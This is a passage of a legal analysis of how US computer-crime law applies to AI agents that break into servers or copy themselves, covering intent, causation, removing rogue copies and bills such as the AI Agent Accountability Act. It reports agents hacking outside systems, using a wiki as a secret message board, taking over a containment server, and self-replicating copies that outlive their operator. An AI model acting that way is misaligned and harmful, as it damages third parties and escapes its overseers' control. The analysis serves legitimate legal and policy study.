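*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, distinguishes agents that do something nobody could have anticipated from agents that act on a broad or vague instruction. Prosecutors have reason to examine vague instructions because people often use them to avoid saying what they mean. For example, a manager might tell an agent to get a competitor's price list by Monday and add that he doesn't care how.

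The manager may have intended the agent to break in if it couldn't get the list lawfully. The Supreme Court has accepted this kind of conditional intent under at least one statute, the federal carjacking law. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a carjacker and his accomplice planned to take cars without hurting anyone, but the accomplice testified that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him trouble. The Court held that the carjacker had the 'intent to kill or seriously injure' that the statute required. By the same reasoning, the manager might be guilty if his messages showed that he intended a break-in as a fallback. In Case 2, the instruction to test the company's own software doesn't suggest any such intent.

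Alston & Bird think a court might treat a company harshly if it deployed highly capable agents while deliberately avoiding questions about how they did their tasks. The legal doctrine is willful blindness, and the leading modern case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong manufacturer bought a French company's deep fryer, copied almost everything except its appearance, and asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents. It didn't tell the lawyer about the copying, and he missed the French company's patent.

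The Supreme Court held that this was equivalent to knowing about the patent. To meet this standard, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. This was a civil patent case, but the justices took the doctrine from criminal law and distinguished it from recklessness. They rejected a lower court's test of deliberate indifference to a known risk as too weak.

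The doctrine could be useful against a manager who avoids confirming where an agent is running. Suppose a colleague tells him that the agent seems to be on another firm's server. He thinks she is probably right, but he turns off the logging so that nobody can confirm it, then sends the agent its next task. A court could fairly treat him as knowing where the agent was.

Willful blindness is harder to prove against a manager who simply never asked. Many companies don't look closely at how their agents finish a job, because they are busy or trust the product, and neither is a deliberate step to avoid the truth. The doctrine also fits poorly with the moment the engineer started the agent on Friday, because it covers facts that a person avoids learning, and the break-in was still only a possibility. Finally, willful blindness is a substitute for knowledge, and the access offences require intention.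 It would be most useful for proving that someone knew access was unauthorised, once other evidence had shown that they wanted the agent to enter the system.

### Repeated incidents as notice

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose product caused an intrusion could say it didn't know the product could do that. He thinks that after the second, third or fourth intrusion, the next one is at least "knowing".

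According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted that its agents used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare, the national health scheme. Google has disclosed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during tests in May. Tucker reports that a Meta model reached the internet during a test and hacked another company.

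These incidents would be strong evidence of recklessness and, in a civil suit, of negligence, since a company that has read about five break-ins can't easily call another one unforeseeable. Calo similarly said that it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that someone could have anticipated an incident now that such incidents have begun to happen.

Kajunju goes further and treats two kinds of knowledge as the same. A company may know that its agents can break into other people's systems without knowing that a particular agent will do so on a particular occasion. Similarly, a car manufacturer knows that some drivers will speed, but it doesn't knowingly speed when it sells a car. The access offences also require intention, so even knowing that a particular agent will break in may not be enough.

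Earlier incidents also matter, and Alston & Bird give most weight to those in which a company ignored warnings, disabled controls or failed to respond to repeated signs of trouble with the same agent or model. OpenAI did respond in early July, when it closed the routes that the agents had found. A defence lawyer would say that people who close such routes before restarting a test believe that the agents will stay inside, much as Morris may have believed that his check for existing copies would prevent crashes. A prosecutor would answer that the fixes lasted a day. That is good evidence that the belief was unreasonable, but someone who believes, even unreasonably, that the agents will stay inside does not intend them to get out.

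Notice helps a prosecutor most when it arrives during the intrusion. If the engineer learns from an alert on Saturday that her agent is on another firm's server, and she tells it to carry on, she has chosen the access and knows she has no permission. If she does nothing, the case is less clear, because the CFAA doesn't expressly require her to call off the agent.

### The Porsche software update

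In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), Porsche sent a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a customer's car, and the customer sued. According to Cohen and colleagues, a federal court in Georgia held that he had adequately alleged the intent that the CFAA requires.

The decision helps prosecutors because it shows that a company can have the required intent while going about its ordinary business, without a hacker's motives, and that it doesn't escape liability merely because the software behaved unexpectedly after arriving.

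But Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars, and only the damage was unexpected, as in *Morris*. The company in Case 2 never sent anything to the other firm. A closer comparison would be an update that Porsche sent to its own test cars and that somehow got into cars built by BMW.

The decision also came early in a civil suit, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a claim. A criminal jury would have to find the intent proved beyond reasonable doubt. *Bowen* might matter if a company deliberately installed an agent on a client's computers and the agent did damage there. Even then, the client's permission would be a problem for a charge under (B) or (C), which apply only to people who had no permission to use the computer.

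### Where lawyers disagree

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for holding the companies responsible. Johnson reports that Ohm suggested to a Senate hearing replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout one of the long accounts of what happened at OpenAI. Ohm said the result would read like a criminal indictment that included the defendant's own confession.

Replacing "AI agent" with "employee" shows that the outward parts of the crime are there, but it also supplies the missing intent. An employee who steals credentials and breaks into Hugging Face has a mental state, and the law attributes it to the employer. When the words change back to "AI agent", the indictment no longer names anyone who intended the access. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent may be doing something intentionally, but that this will be "pretty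 hard to attribute to the companies".

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". His opinion deserves particular weight because he helped write the Department's policies on when to bring such charges. Sokhansanj (2026) similarly writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act because AI agents are testing this assumption.

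Some former prosecutors are less sure that the companies are safe from prosecution. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent caused substantial damage, he said, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. He may be right about what prosecutors might try, but it is less clear that they could prove any of the CFAA's damage offences.

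The Pixel Envy blog post *Who Is Legally to Blame for Autonomous A.I. Hacks?* objects to the whole discussion, finding it strange that plainly illegal acts become a grey area when a highly valued AI company is responsible. The government has pursued individuals over much less than the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Above the Law, prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz with 13 felonies for downloading academic articles in bulk, although he was entitled to read them, and he died before his trial. But Swartz meant to download the articles. An individual programmer whose agent unexpectedly broke into a server could point to a lack of intent, just as OpenAI could.

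The same difficulty arises outside hacking. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* imagines a trading agent that has learned from an old copy of the US Code, from before Congress expressly banned spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders to move the market and cancelling them before anyone can accept. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it often. Nobody at the firm knew about the outdated material, so no human knowingly broke the law, and the staff were at worst negligent.

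### What prosecutors have done

On 2 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and the statutes on identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that is then used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

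This clearly covers the man in Case 1, who ordered an agent to spread, but it adds little in Case 2. A president can tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue first, but only Congress can change what counts as a federal crime, and the order applies to access that is already illegal. Cohen and colleagues write that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face legal exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier. The order may well have made an investigation more likely, but it did not lower the standard of intent. Alston & Bird also note that the order doesn't expand the scope of the CFAA.

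Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it discovered the intrusion, but by 24 September the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into any of the autonomous hacks, according to Tucker. At a congressional hearing the week before, FBI Director Kash Patel had called the hacks "the new frontier". He said the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", and should not punish someone who had made a model lawfully if a criminal later altered it. Neither description fits OpenAI or the company in Case 2, because nobody built their agents to commit a crime and no criminal altered them. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law.

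Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* on 13 October that the intrusions had led to an inquiry by California's attorney general but no criminal charges. None appear to have followed by early December. The victims haven't taken the matter to civil court either. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he had no plans to sue OpenAI, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

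*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a hearing on the hacks that the House Oversight Committee held on 2 December. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws such as the CFAA were inadequate before Congress considered new ones. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, urged Congress to use existing law. He argued that the incidents resulted from human decisions, since people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and set the objectives. He said the law could require them to do this with reasonable care.

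Chilson is right about the decisions, but reasonable care is the standard for negligence, which a victim could rely on in a civil suit. A prosecutor using the CFAA's access and damage offences could prove that every one of those decisions was careless without proving that anyone intended to break in or cause damage.

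## Copying that breaks into nothing, and copies with no operator

Case 3, in which a company's agent copies itself onto a machine the company has rented, is easier to decide than Case 2 because the question of intent doesn't arise. Computer crime statutes forbid entering computers without permission and damaging what is on them. They don't forbid replication, so copying that involves neither is lawful under them even if somebody planned it.

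### A rented server and a published model

Suppose a freight company gives an AI agent a cloud account, a $10,000 budget and the job of replanning a year's deliveries. The agent runs on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone may download. Partway through, it works out that two machines would finish sooner. It uses the account to rent a server with two H100 processors, downloads the 119 gigabytes of weights from Hugging Face, installs the software that runs them and gives the new copy half of the routes. At the prices Air and colleagues give, a week's rental costs between $840 and $1,344.

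The agent accesses two computers, but the CFAA doesn't punish either kind of access. Hugging Face's server lets anyone download the file. The provider set aside the rented server for the company to log in to, as it does for every customer.

Authorization could be in doubt only if the provider's terms of service banned programs that copy themselves. Kerr argues that access should count as unauthorized only when someone gets around a restriction in the computer's code, such as a password check, and not when they merely break a contract with its owner. Otherwise, he warns, millions of people could be criminals for breaking terms they never read. The Supreme Court left this question open in *Van Buren*, but the Justice Department's charging policy tells prosecutors not to bring a case merely because someone broke a public web service's terms, though the provider could still close the account.

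The copy does no damage either. It fills a blank disk and keeps two processors busy, which is what the company is paying for. The provider has one fewer server to rent to others, but it chose to rent this one out.

An engineer who ordered fifty copies in writing and paid for fifty servers would not have committed a computer crime. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that earns money, keeps it in a cryptocurrency wallet it controls, and pays for its own computing, storage and tools. Once its savings exceed a set "replication budget", it rents another machine and installs a copy of itself there. Some cloud services already accept cryptocurrency. If every host agrees to the rental and is paid, such a system could spread widely without anyone breaking the CFAA.

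### Changes that bring in an offence

The freight company's position changes if the agent runs out of money, finds another customer's password in a public code repository and rents the server on that customer's account. Kerr gives using a stolen password as an example of bypassing a code-based restriction. The likely federal offence is (a)(2), obtaining information through unauthorised access, since the agent would have to read something on the account to use it. If a person had planned this to get free computing, the fraud offence, (a)(4), would also apply once the computing was worth more than $5,000 in a year. But if nobody planned it, a prosecutor has the same trouble proving intent as in Case 2.

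The agent might instead install another company's secret weights rather than published ones. If it broke into that company's server to get them, (a)(2) applies again, and the crime is a felony if the weights are worth more than $5,000. If an employee who was entitled to use the weights passed them on, the better charge is theft of trade secrets, a federal crime that requires the defendant to intend to benefit someone other than the owner and to know or intend that the theft will harm the owner.

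The agent might also open a new account under an invented name, because the host rents only to humans. The host would have let the agent in, so unauthorised access would be hard to prove. A person who arranged the deception could instead be charged with wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by lying over an electronic network.

Suppose a university's server sits idle between midnight and six, and an agent gets into it, runs a copy during those hours and removes every trace before morning. There may be little or no damage, because nobody wanted the machine at that time and its files are intact. The entry may still violate (a)(2), but California's *Penal Code Section 502* (2024) fits better, because a person commits an offence under it by knowingly using "computer services", which include computer time and storage, without permission.

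Harm affects only the sentence for this Californian offence. A first violation that causes no injury carries up to a year in jail if the services were worth $950 or less, and up to three years if they were worth more. Using two H100s for six hours a night would exceed $950 after about 20 to 32 nights. The section lets employees use up to $250 worth of computing outside their work. But the offence requires that a person knew about the use, so a university employee who ran the model overnight could be guilty, while a company whose agent did it unasked probably wouldn't be.

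### A model that can copy itself but was not built to

California's offence of introducing a "computer contaminant" comes closest to a ban on replication, because its definition mentions self-replicating instructions. The instructions must be "designed to" do things such as altering or transmitting information without the owner's permission. The offence dates from about 1990, and *Overview of Recent Changes in California Computer Crime Laws* (DeGroot, 1991) covers the criminalisation of "computer contamination". Legislators kept the words "designed to" when they amended the section in 2009 and 2019.

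An ordinary worm meets the requirement because somebody wrote its copying routine, but a general-purpose model has no such routine. Its developer trained it to write programs and operate computers, and those skills happen to be enough to install a copy of a model. A crowbar maker knows that burglars use crowbars, but few people would say the maker designed crowbars for burglary. Similarly, a developer's knowledge that its model can replicate doesn't show that the developer designed it to do so.

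The answer could change if a developer deliberately trained a model on thousands of examples of breaking into servers and installing itself. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention covers tools made "primarily" for crime, but California's definition of a contaminant doesn't include that word. One deliberately added ability might therefore make a model a contaminant under California law, even if people mostly use it for spreadsheets.

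A prosecutor could also rely on the commands that the agent wrote to copy itself, rather than on the model. The commands are clearly instructions, whereas a defence lawyer might argue that weights are only numbers. They also have an obvious purpose, and the definition doesn't require a human to have designed them. This seems to be the better argument on the definition, but the offence itself requires a person to introduce the contaminant "knowingly", and in Case 2 nobody at the company knew that the commands existed.

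The freight company's copy isn't a contaminant under any of these readings. The developer of the weights lets anyone copy them and the provider lets the company fill the disk, so the agent has the information owner's permission for everything it transmits.

### Copies that make copies

In Case 4, copies keep running after the company that started the first one has closed. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) describes a full escape of this kind as hypothetical but perhaps not far off.

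An ordinary worm has come close to having no operator. In 2020 a hacking group linked to China released a version of the PlugX malware that spread through USB drives. It spread so widely that its operators probably couldn't manage all the infected machines and abandoned its control server. The security firm Sekoia took over the server's address in September 2023. According to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*, Sekoia counted about 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries contacting the server over six months, and about 20,000 new infections a day.

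The CFAA's damage offences require the damage to be "a result of" the defendant's conduct. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a case about a heroin dealer whose customer died, the Supreme Court read similar words to mean that the result wouldn't have happened without the conduct. Damage from any later copy of that worm meets this test, even on a machine infected three years after anyone last controlled the worm, because the copy wouldn't exist if the worm's author hadn't written the first one.

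The test alone covers too many people, because the copies also wouldn't exist without those who trained the model or made the processors. Courts therefore also ask whether the result is connected closely enough to a person's conduct to fairly hold that person responsible. Lawyers call this requirement legal or proximate cause.

*Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), a civil case, raised much the same problem. A railroad in Syracuse, New York, carelessly set its own woodshed on fire with an engine, and the fire spread to a house 130 feet away. New York's highest court held that the railroad didn't have to pay for the house because the loss was too remote. Under that approach, a person who releases a worm might be responsible only for the first machine it enters. Most other states' courts refused to follow the decision, and courts today are more likely to ask whether that kind of harm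 was foreseeable than to count the steps leading to it.

Counting steps would also have absurd results for self-copying programs. A man who started a chain like the one in the Palisade experiment, in which each copy broke into the next server, could damage a hundred machines but only one of them directly. He would fall below the ten-computer threshold for a felony, even though Congress added that threshold with this conduct in mind.

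Courts haven't had to work any of this out in worm cases, because the code followed its author's rules. The PlugX worm checks every 30 seconds for a USB drive to infect because someone wrote it to do that, and the copy on the thousandth machine carries out the same instruction as the first. Morris lost control of how many copies of his worm there were, but each copy still followed the program he had written.

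An AI copy can depart from what anyone wrote by choosing a new target, inventing a new way in or reinterpreting its task, and the next copy may start from the altered version. A defence lawyer would argue that these choices break the chain of causation. When a second person freely chooses to do something harmful, criminal law often stops treating the first person as its cause. In an English case, Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest court, overturned Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the other man had made a free and informed decision.

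This rule doesn't carry over easily to AI, because it depends on the second person being responsible for their own choice, and the law doesn't treat an AI system as a person who can be responsible. A court that followed *Amazon v. Perplexity* in calling an agent a tool would find it awkward to treat the tool's decisions like those of Kennedy's friend. It would more likely treat them like the behaviour of an animal or a fire, and ask what the defendant could have foreseen.

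The man in Case 1 told his agent to spread from server to server. If a fifth-generation copy gets into a hospital's server through a flaw that nobody knew about when he started, he is still the cause. He used an AI because it could find its own way in, so he can't easily object to being held responsible when it does. If that copy instead reads a web page on which a stranger has planted the instruction to encrypt every file and demand a ransom, his responsibility for the ransom is much weaker, because another person has deliberately intervened. The hardest of these examples is a copy that starts demanding ransoms for no discoverable reason. Under the Model Penal Code, the question would be whether the harm was "too remote or accidental" to have a just bearing on his guilt, which gives a jury a lot of discretion.

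For copies that began as in Case 2, a court may never have to decide causation. The company set the events in motion, but the access offences fail if nobody there intended the first break-in, however many generations of copies followed.

### Failing to stop a copy

A person's mental state can change after the copying has started. Suppose the founder of the defunct company reads about strange software on hijacked servers and recognises her old agent. She now knows what she didn't know when it first got out, and she still has a credential that would shut the copies down, but she does nothing because she doesn't want the publicity.

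Criminal law punishes people for doing nothing only if they had a legal duty to act. In *Jones v. United States* (1962), a case about a baby who died of neglect, a federal appeals court in Washington listed the usual sources of such a duty: a statute, a relationship such as parenthood, a contract, or having begun to care for someone helpless and shut them off from other help. None of these obviously covers the founder, unless a contract with a customer or a host required her to keep the agent under control.

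She may have a duty to act because she created the danger. James Miller, a squatter in an English house, fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep. In 1983 the House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson, because a person who accidentally starts a fire and then notices it has to do what they reasonably can about it. Massachusetts's highest court reasoned similarly in *Commonwealth v. Levesque* (2002). Six firefighters had died in a fire at an empty warehouse, and the court allowed manslaughter charges against the two people who had accidentally started it and failed to report it.

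The comparison with the founder is fair as a matter of blame, but it is hard to fit to the CFAA's wording. Arson and manslaughter are defined by results, which a person can cause by letting a fire burn, but the access offences require an act, and it is a stretch to call ignoring a news report "accessing" a computer. The transmission offence, (a)(5)(A), raises the same difficulty because the founder must have knowingly caused a transmission. A prosecutor might argue that she knowingly causes every transmission the copies make from then on. But (a)(1) of the same section expressly punishes inaction, since it covers a person who keeps defence secrets and "fails to deliver" them to an official. A defence lawyer would say that Congress knew how to punish a failure to act and didn't do so for damage. Because the rule of lenity favours the founder, that argument would probably succeed.

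She would face much more legal risk if she did anything to help the copies. Giving them a new task or another stolen password would be an act, and she would now be doing it knowingly. But topping up the account for copies on lawfully rented servers would be no more criminal than the freight company's bill.

A bystander is in a different position because they didn't create the danger. A stranger who watches someone drown usually commits no crime in the United States, and a security researcher who spots AI copies on other people's machines has no greater duty to act. One reason for the rule is that if a thousand people knew about a danger, it would be hard to say which of them should be punished. Another reason in the researcher's case is that intervening might itself be a crime.

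Sekoia faced this problem with PlugX. The worm had a built-in command to delete itself, and Sekoia controlled the address from which to send it. But sending it would have altered thousands of computers without their owners' permission. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but has no similar exemption for companies trying to help. Sekoia gave its data to the authorities in the affected countries and let them decide what to do.

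### Removing code when there is nobody to charge

The American authorities chose to delete PlugX from infected machines. French police had gained access to its control server, and from August 2024 the FBI worked with them to send the delete command to machines in the United States. The FBI first tested the command to make sure that it didn't affect other files. By the time the last of nine warrants expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Most owners didn't know their machines were infected, so the FBI notified them through their internet providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that ten other countries disinfected machines under the supervision of the Paris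 prosecutor.

The warrants rested on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Before 2016, the government might have needed a separate warrant in each of the 94 federal court districts to clean up a large botnet. An amendment that year lets one judge authorise remote searches everywhere, if the investigation concerns an offence under (a)(5) and the damaged computers are in at least five districts. The Department of Justice's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not Too Big to Investigate* emphasises that the amendment changed only which court can act. Investigators must still show probable cause, a fair probability that what they want to seize is connected with a crime.

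They don't have to show who committed it. On 31 August 2026, officials and the security firm CrowdStrike shut down Sality, a botnet that had infected more than 11 million devices since 2003. Officials didn't name the person or group behind it (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). Not knowing who the defendant is therefore doesn't prevent the removal of the copies in Case 4.

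In the Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, filed for the last PlugX warrant, an FBI agent wrote that "unauthorized infections" of American computers violate (a)(5)(A). That is a safe assumption when state-sponsored hackers wrote the malware, but the offence requires a person who knowingly caused a transmission and intended damage. If an AI system infected the machines and nobody meant it to, there may be no violation to support a warrant.

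A judge would probably sign the first warrant. Investigators who find identical AI copies on five hundred servers can't tell at first whether someone ordered the copies to spread, and probable cause doesn't require them to show that someone more likely than not did. But the government's authority to remove the copies weakens as the evidence that nobody is guilty gets stronger, which becomes a problem if the company's logs later prove that the spread was an accident. The special rule for botnets doesn't cover copies on lawfully rented servers, because those machines aren't damaged.

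The government has tools besides warrants. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), except for the PlugX example and the last row.

| Measure | Legal basis | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting code remotely | Warrant under Rule 41 | Probable cause of a crime | PlugX, 2024–25 |
| Taking domain names, money or equipment | Criminal or civil forfeiture | A conviction, or a lawsuit against property linked to a crime | A botnet's domain, 2018 |
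| Ordering others to block the code's communications | Injunction under 18 U.S.C. sections 1345 and 2521 | Fraud or unlawful interception | Gameover Zeus, 2014 |
| Private lawsuit | CFAA, intellectual property and tort law | A legal wrong against the company suing | Microsoft against Trickbot, 2020 |
| Closing an account or deleting a copy | The host's contract and its ownership of the machine | The host's own decision | Any cloud provider |

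Civil forfeiture could be used to take money from an AI agent's own wallet without convicting an owner, because the lawsuit is against the money itself. The money must still have come from a crime or been used in one, so forfeiture would not reach money that an agent earns lawfully and uses to rent servers. California's forfeiture rule is narrower, since it covers only equipment and data that belong to the defendant.

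Court orders also need a technical means of carrying them out. PlugX had a delete command, which an AI system might not have. CrowdStrike cut off machines infected with Sality from the malware's operator by feeding them false information. The malware stayed on the devices, and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to find and clean them. Cutting contact is very effective against a botnet that needs orders, but an AI copy with its own weights and its own task has no operator to be cut off from. Removing it might mean breaking into each machine. The FBI did something similar to the Russian botnet Cyclops Blink in 2022, without the device owners' permission, and CyberScoop reported that legal experts questioned how far Rule 41 should allow this.

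Owners and hosts can avoid most of these problems. The owner of a hijacked server needs no warrant to delete a copy from it, and may let the FBI delete it instead. A cloud provider can usually suspend a customer who breaks its terms, and can switch off a server when the prepaid money runs out. Neither the owner nor the provider has to prove that anyone committed a crime.

A hosting provider must first find the copy and want to remove it. A provider that is paid on time may notice nothing wrong, and merely hosting the copy wouldn't make the provider an accomplice, since aiding a crime requires an intention to help. If the provider does close the account, an agent with money can rent from another one, perhaps in another country. Copies on household devices, such as television boxes, have no professional host, and the owners have probably never checked what the devices are running.

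## Proposals to change the law

If an AI system breaks into a hosting company's machines and copies itself there, the company can delete the copy, but there may be nobody to convict for the break-in. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anyone being "liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close this gap, but none had become law by early December 2026. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

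### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act is the proposal that deals most directly with Case 2, in which a company's agent breaks into another firm's server without being told to. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to introduce it.

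The bill would amend the CFAA to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a different standard for each. A developer would be liable if it had no reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking.

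The operator standard is odd, because recklessness is a person's attitude to a risk and the law doesn't attribute attitudes to software. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a simpler version, under which users would be liable for reckless deployment. The outcome of Case 2 depends on which version Congress enacts.

If reckless deployment is enough, the engineer who started the agent on Friday could be convicted even if she never meant to enter the other firm's server. A prosecutor would have to show that she knew of a serious risk that the agent would attack outside machines and had no good reason to run it anyway. The case against her would be strong if she had read about the Hugging Face intrusion, then given her agent an open internet connection and left it unattended for the weekend. If she had cut the test machine off from the internet and the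 agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw, she would have a good defence.

If the bill instead requires an engineer to know what the agent will do, it adds much less. It would cover an engineer who restarts an agent after it has broken into the same server three weekends in a row, but a court might find that she had the required intent even under the present Act.

The developer standard is the bigger change. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and under the bill it would apply to whether the agent could hack, not whether it would do so on a particular occasion. Elimu Kajunju argues that companies can't plead ignorance after several intrusions. That argument is weak under current law because Kajunju equates knowing that an agent could hack with knowing that it would. Under the bill, it would be enough that the developer should have known the agent could. Developers routinely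 measure their models' hacking ability, so most trials would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

In October 2026 three federal bodies published ten practices for handling incidents while training or testing advanced agents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bodies urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of agents' reach. The practices are voluntary, but a prosecutor could use them to show a court what a careful developer does. OpenAI would have to explain why it restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of the server meant to contain them.

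The bill might also make a developer liable in Case 1, in which a man orders an agent to spread. Under present law, the man is guilty, but the company that supplied the model is not his accomplice unless it meant to help him. The bill's developer standard doesn't require that intent. The company's lawyers would probably argue that the man's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. LawAI, a legal research organisation, warns that courts may accept that argument under existing law, so Congress would do well to address it in the bill.

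Case 3 stays lawful, because the agent copies itself onto a machine its company has rented and hacks nothing. The bill addresses hacking and the harm it does, not copying as such. An agent that breaks into a server and leaves a copy of itself there would fall under the same provisions as one that breaks in and leaves a keylogger.

In Case 4, where copies keep running after the company has closed, the bill would cover only some of them. An engineer who recklessly started the original would still be liable for the copies on hijacked servers, if a court accepted that she had caused what the later copies did. The developer might also be liable, if it was a different company. The copies on rented servers are as lawful as in Case 3. It is less clear whether a founder who discovers the hijacked servers and does nothing would be liable. A court would have to decide whether someone who could stop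 an agent, but gives it no commands, still operates it.

The Attorney General and state attorneys general could both bring cases, including for conspiracy and attempt. The federal government can already prosecute CFAA offences, so the states' role would be the new part. That role could matter a great deal under an administration that prefers voluntary commitments from AI companies. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

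Several Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee worried more about competition with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa told the hearing that the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind. Her argument is stronger against limits on model capability than against this bill, which would let a developer build a model as capable as it liked if it took reasonable precautions. Precautions take time, though, and a developer who risks prison may adopt more of them than Congress intended.

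### A crime of careless release

Congress could also make it a crime to release a dangerous system. The offence would cover anyone who recklessly or negligently runs or publishes a system able to break into or damage other people's computers, if the system then does such damage. This would fill the kind of gap that Mishcon de Reya identified in British law. The Hawley and Murphy bill contains something like this offence, but no other bill appears to propose it.

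The CFAA included a version of this proposal from 1994 to 1996, a misdemeanour of reckless transmission that didn't require an intentional break-in. That offence would have fitted Case 2 better than anything in the Act today. The engineer knowingly sent the command that started the agent, so the dispute would have been over whether the risk she took was reckless.

American law sometimes sends people to prison for something they never intended, though the usual objection is that it shouldn't. Edward Hanousek supervised track maintenance for a railroad in Alaska, including a site where contractors were quarrying rock beside an oil pipeline. In 1994, while he was off duty at home, a backhoe operator hit the pipeline and spilled heating oil into the Skagway River. A jury convicted Hanousek of negligently discharging oil under the Clean Water Act because he had failed to protect the pipeline,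 and he received six months in prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in 1999, holding that ordinary negligence was enough.

Like the engineer in Case 2, Hanousek was at home when something under his supervision did harm, but he ran an industrial site next to an oil pipeline and had good reason to think about spills. Many people who start AI agents are office workers who accept the default settings. A bookkeeper whose agent breaks into a supplier's server while looking for an invoice may have been careless, but few people would want to prosecute her. Recklessness is the better standard for a crime of this kind because it excludes people who never thought of the danger.

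Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, objected on different grounds, telling Johnson that it was unclear whether changing the CFAA would help, since laws of this kind are supposed to be technology neutral. California's definition of a computer contaminant shows why that principle is sensible. It refers to programs "designed to" spread, which described the worms of its time but is a poor fit for a general-purpose AI model.

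An offence of reckless release doesn't have to mention AI. The 1994 text referred only to a program, information, code or command. Neutral wording also covers more people, including a student whose badly written web crawler takes a small shop's website offline, or an office worker in the 1990s who didn't scan a floppy disk for viruses. Congress could exclude most of them by requiring damage to at least ten computers, or one of the other serious harms that already make a CFAA offence a felony.

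### Strict liability

A prosecutor or claimant relying on strict liability wouldn't have to prove what anyone at the company knew. Criminal law has a few examples of this. The president of a supermarket chain was fined a total of $250 after rats got into a Baltimore warehouse, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). He had told subordinates to deal with the problem, but under food law it was enough that he had the authority to prevent the violation.

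A rule like that could make a company's head of security legally responsible for what its agents do. It would be much harder to justify if it carried the CFAA's penalties, which run to ten years in prison for intentional damage. The Ninth Circuit allowed strict liability for damage in *Sablan* because the defendant had deliberately broken in, which nobody did in Case 2.

Most proposals use civil liability, in which the company pays the victim and nobody is convicted of a crime. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

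Georgetown professor Paul Ohm would apply strict liability to developers and deployers, but only for serious physical injury or death. He also suggested that Congress let people sue under the CFAA when an AI agent attacks them. The Act already allows some civil suits, but the victim must show a violation, so a suit over unauthorised access raises the same problem of intent as a prosecution.

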